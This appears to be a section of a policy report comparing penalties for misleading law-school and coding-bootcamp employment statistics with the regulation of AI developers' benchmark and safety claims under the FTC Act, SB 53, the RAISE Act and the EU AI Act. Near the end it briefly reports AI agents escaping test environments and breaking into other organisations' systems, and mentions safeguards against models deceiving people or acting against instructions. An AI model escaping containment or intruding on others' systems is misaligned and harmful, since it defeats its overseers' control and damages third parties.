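The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined BloomTech $64,235 and its chief executive, Austen Allred, $100,000. The company's fine would have been $5 million, but the Bureau reduced it because BloomTech had documented that it couldn't pay. BloomTech had signed more than 11,000 income-share agreements, and graduates who completed theirs paid about $24,000 on average, so the company's fine was less than it would collect from three completed agreements at that average.

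The rest of the order mattered more. It permanently banned BloomTech from consumer lending and banned Allred from student lending for ten years. It also canceled the remaining debt of graduates who had finished at least a year earlier and had made no payments in the past year. For some other graduates who earned $70,000 or less, it capped payments at the upfront price of the course.

However, this relief applied only to contracts that BloomTech still owned, not to those it had sold to investors. Students whose contracts had been sold had the least protection, because BloomTech had also left out a federally required notice that would have let them raise their complaints about the school against whoever bought the debt.

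The order against Allred is unusual among these cases because it names the person who made the claims. The Bureau found that he knew they were false or was recklessly indifferent to whether they were true. An industry ban still applies to an executive who starts another company, whereas a company's fines can go unpaid if it goes bankrupt.

### Why law graduates mostly lost in court

Graduates of several law schools sued over employment figures in the early 2010s, and judges dismissed most of the best-known cases before trial. In *Gomez-Jimenez v New York Law Sch* (App Div, 1st Dept 2012), graduates alleged that New York Law School had hidden how many jobs were part-time or temporary, calculated average salaries from a deliberately small group, and hired unemployed graduates as short-term research assistants to count them as employed. The judges ruled for the school even though, at this stage,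 they had to assume that all of this was true.

The judges reasoned that the school had never said the jobs were full-time, and that it had disclosed how few graduates its salary figures came from. They found the figures "unquestionably incomplete" but not false, and held that a business doesn't break New York's consumer law by publishing truthful information and letting customers draw their own conclusions. The graduates could not sue for concealment either, because a school and an applicant are ordinary parties to a sale, and neither owes the other full disclosure. The judges still criticized the school's practice as "statistical gamesmanship" and said it had an ethical duty of "absolute candor", though no court could enforce that duty. New York's highest court declined to hear an appeal.

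Twelve graduates of the Thomas M. Cooley Law School in Michigan lost for similar reasons. Cooley had reported that 76% of its 2010 graduates were employed, with an average starting salary "for all graduates" of $54,796. The graduates argued that any reasonable reader would take the 76% to mean proper legal jobs, when it could include work as a barista. In *MacDonald v. Thomas M. Cooley Law School* (2013), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the figure was "objectively true" because Cooley had never claimed that the jobs were full-time or needed a law degree.

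The salary figure was harder to defend because it did not actually cover all graduates. ABA Journal's *Cooley law grads lose appeal in suit over employment stats* explains that the court considered it unreasonable to rely on the headline figure, because the same report showed that it came from survey answers. About 83% of the class had answered, and according to the complaint, Cooley never checked the answers. If the 76% was a share of those who answered, the true rate for the whole class could have been anywhere from 63% to 80%, even if every answer was accurate.

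The court gave a third reason, which matters for AI. Michigan's consumer protection law covers only purchases for personal, family or household use. The graduates had studied law to earn a living, so the court treated their degrees as business purchases, like a truck bought for work. By that reasoning, the law would not cover students who enrolled because of a misleading employment rate.

One case did reach a jury, Anna Alaburda's suit against Thomas Jefferson School of Law in San Diego, which she lost in 2016. McEntee wrote in Above the Law that, according to one juror, the jury considered only whether the school had deliberately falsified the underlying data. A school that accurately counted every kind of job would pass that test even if its advertisement was misleading.

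These rulings have some justification, because a seller liable for every conclusion a buyer drew from a true statement could hardly publish any statistic. But the judges assumed that applicants would notice what a number left out, and many did not. Even DeVry's president had misunderstood the 90% figure.

### Why regulators did better than graduates

New York's attorney general settled with DeVry and Flatiron over figures that were also true in a narrow sense. In January 2017, DeVry agreed to pay $2.25 million in restitution and $500,000 in penalties, fees and costs. Flatiron agreed to pay $375,000. No judge ruled on either claim, so the attorney general might have lost in court. But the office could demand documents before suing, while the graduates who sued New York Law School and Cooley lost before they could make the schools hand over their records.

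The schools' own records were decisive in the strongest cases. DeVry and BloomTech both had worse numbers on file than the ones they advertised, so neither could easily call the advertised numbers an honest mistake. Corinthian's files included the start dates of its graduates' old jobs. Cooley had only unverified survey answers, so even a successful plaintiff might have found nothing to compare with the published rate.

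Enforcement also depended on how specific the claim was. Investigators could check terms in DeVry's claim, such as "actively seeking employment", against its files, but Cooley's phrase, "percentage of graduates employed", was too vague to be false. Sellers therefore have a reason to be vague unless a rule tells them exactly what to report. The ABA later adopted such rules, under which a law school makes a false statement if it reports that a graduate working as a barista has a long-term, full-time job that requires passing the bar.

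AI buyers who sued over a misleading headline score would probably face the same obstacles as the law graduates did. A court that followed the Cooley ruling could find that OpenAI's 25% for o3 and Meta's leaderboard score were literally true, and that customers should have read the details both companies published. Many customers also buy AI models for work, and Michigan's consumer law would not cover those purchases.

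### Two accuracy claims that regulators challenged

Consumer protection law already covers AI companies' performance claims, and regulators have used it against small firms. In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado of exaggerating how well its software could tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but independent testing found 53% on general text, about the same as a coin toss. According to the FTC, the company said it had developed the tool with a wide range of writing, but the underlying model was trained to work on academic texts. The 98% figure may therefore have been roughly right for essays but far too high for the blog posts that customers wanted to check.

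Workado paid no fine. Under the FTC's order, which became final in August 2025, it must have reliable evidence before it makes any claim about accuracy, keep that evidence, tell customers about the settlement, and file compliance reports. Each violation of the order could cost it up to $53,088.

In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold software that summarized patients' records for hospitals. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (how often the software made a serious false statement) below 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general considered this figure likely to be inaccurate. By the same reasoning that applies to safety tests with no failures, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 summaries without a severe error to support the claim with 95% confidence. Checking them by hand, at five minutes each, would take 25,000 hours.

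Pieces denied wrongdoing, maintained that it had stated its rate accurately, and paid nothing. It agreed that when it advertises such a figure, it will either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor support it. Flatiron agreed to similar terms for its employment rate.

Both cases succeeded because the company had made a precise, testable claim. The claim that a model is "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks" is harder to disprove, since the developer chose which benchmarks to test.

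The FTC would also find it harder to win a payment like DeVry's now. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could no longer get money for consumers through the court procedure it had used against DeVry. The FTC can still order a company to stop, and it has a slower way to seek money for consumers if the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim.

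### What the new AI laws forbid

California and New York have each passed a law covering developers of the most advanced models, and the European Union has a broader AI Act. None of these laws treats an exaggerated programming score the way the FTC treated Workado's claim of 98% accuracy.

| Law | False statements it covers | Maximum fine | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Deceptive claims to customers, including test scores | Usually none for a first offence | FTC |
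| California's SB 53 | Claims about catastrophic risk or compliance with the developer's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | False statements in connection with the safety duties it imposes | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's formal requests | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

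SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. That definition would cover a false statement that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but not a misleading chart of programming scores. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a developer that builds an equally capable model with less computing could be exempt.

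Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a model the law covers. They may redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The requirement to keep the full text is one of the law's best provisions, because investigators can compare it with the public version. But the law doesn't require developers to keep every test run, so a regulator may still be unable to tell whether a published result was the best of 27.

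A developer does not break the California law by making a statement in good faith that was reasonable at the time. Anthropic's July explanation of the break-ins, which it withdrew in September, would probably meet that standard if the company believed it and had good grounds to. BloomTech's 86% figure would not, because the company was giving investors a much lower one.

The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws that expressly punishes incomplete information, but only when a company gives it to the Commission. A developer could leave an unfavorable result out of its launch announcement without breaking that rule, as long as it hands the result over when the Commission asks. The Commission can also demand access to the model and run its own tests. The Department of Education had less power over Everest, because it could not check the school's placement rates by repeating the graduates' job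 searches.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets a misled customer sue. In the EU, companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission's AI Office, but the Commission decides whether to act. California does let employees sue if a developer punishes them for reporting certain dangers. This protection may prove useful, because the people who knew that DeVry's 90% placement figure was misleading were its employees.

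### An alleged breach and two inquiries

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI's own framework required extra protection at that rating, in case the model deceived people or acted against instructions, and that OpenAI had not applied it. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the protection was needed only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied.

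SB 53 holds a developer to a framework that the developer writes itself, much as DeVry wrote its own definition of an active job search. If the wording is vague, the developer can usually interpret it in a way that counts as compliance. Being held to its promises also gives the developer a reason to promise less in the next version.

The FTC began a broader inquiry in the summer of 2026. It has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. In late October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A subpoena is a request for evidence, not a finding of fault,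 but it could give the agency internal results to compare with the public ones, as it had in its case against DeVry.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. The investigations concern agents that escaped from test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think the exemption covers these incidents, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). However, the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. The Commission would have to decide whether that includes a test that was meant to be simulated but reached real computers by mistake.

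### Fines and revenue

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Suppose one company earns half of that. The maximum fine for a first violation in California or New York, $1 million, would equal about ten minutes of its revenue. The EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion, or eleven days' revenue, though it would be lower at first because the EU bases the fine on the previous year's turnover and these companies are growing fast.

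A fine also has to be large enough to make up for the cases that nobody catches. If an exaggerated safety claim brings in $20 million of extra sales and the developer has a one-in-five chance of being fined, the fine must exceed $100 million for the exaggeration to lose money on average. These numbers are invented, but $1 million would be too little for a company of this size under any plausible numbers.

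Regulators could reach higher total penalties by counting each false statement separately, as the Department of Education did with Heald's placement rates. If a developer repeats one false claim in a system card, a launch post and a sales presentation, the courts will have to decide whether that is one violation or three under SB 53.

A small fine can still hurt a developer if it comes with a public finding. A bank or hospital may stop buying from a developer if a court finds that the developer lied about safety, and losing those customers could cost far more than $1 million. But this works only if the finding comes quickly. BloomTech's penalty came about seven years after its first inflated rates, and DeVry's federal settlement came nearly nine years after its campaign began. In that time, a model on the market today will probably have been replaced several times.

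### Would penalties make developers disclose less?

A developer that publishes a 200-page system card gives a prosecutor more statements to challenge than one that publishes a single page. Lawyers may therefore advise companies to say less, to replace numbers with general assurances, or not to run tests that might produce awkward results. The 2026 inquiries could have this effect, because they concern incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic largely disclosed themselves. If the companies that searched their records and published what they found are the ones subpoenaed, a competitor may decide it is safer not to search its own.

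This objection to punishing every error is serious, but it is weaker where publication is compulsory. A law school can't leave out its unemployed graduates to reduce the risk of a lawsuit, because the ABA requires it to report them. SB 53 also requires developers to publish their risk assessments, but only as summaries, which they can word very cautiously.

Law schools published more employment data after the lawsuits. When McEntee's group first asked schools to publish a detailed employment report that they already received each year, none did. By 2016 more than 60% did, although the ABA did not require it. The comparison is imperfect because most of the schools that went to court had won and may have felt safe. Still, public criticism and the threat of lawsuits didn't stop schools from publishing more.

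Regulators can also aim penalties at concealment, and BloomTech's order contains a good model. The company got its $4.9 million reduction on the basis of sworn financial statements, and it owes the full amount if it left out an important asset or misstated its value. An AI law could similarly set a low penalty, or none, for a developer that finds its own mistake and promptly corrects the record, and a very high one for a developer that publishes a result while holding a worse one that it knows to be more accurate.

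A developer could still avoid such a rule by never running the second test, since it would then have no worse result to hide. Investigators could have asked Corinthian's managers why their files listed a job at Taco Bell, but nobody can subpoena the results of a test that a company decided not to run. Penalties for false statements therefore need to be combined with a minimum list of tests, and so far only the EU comes close to requiring one.
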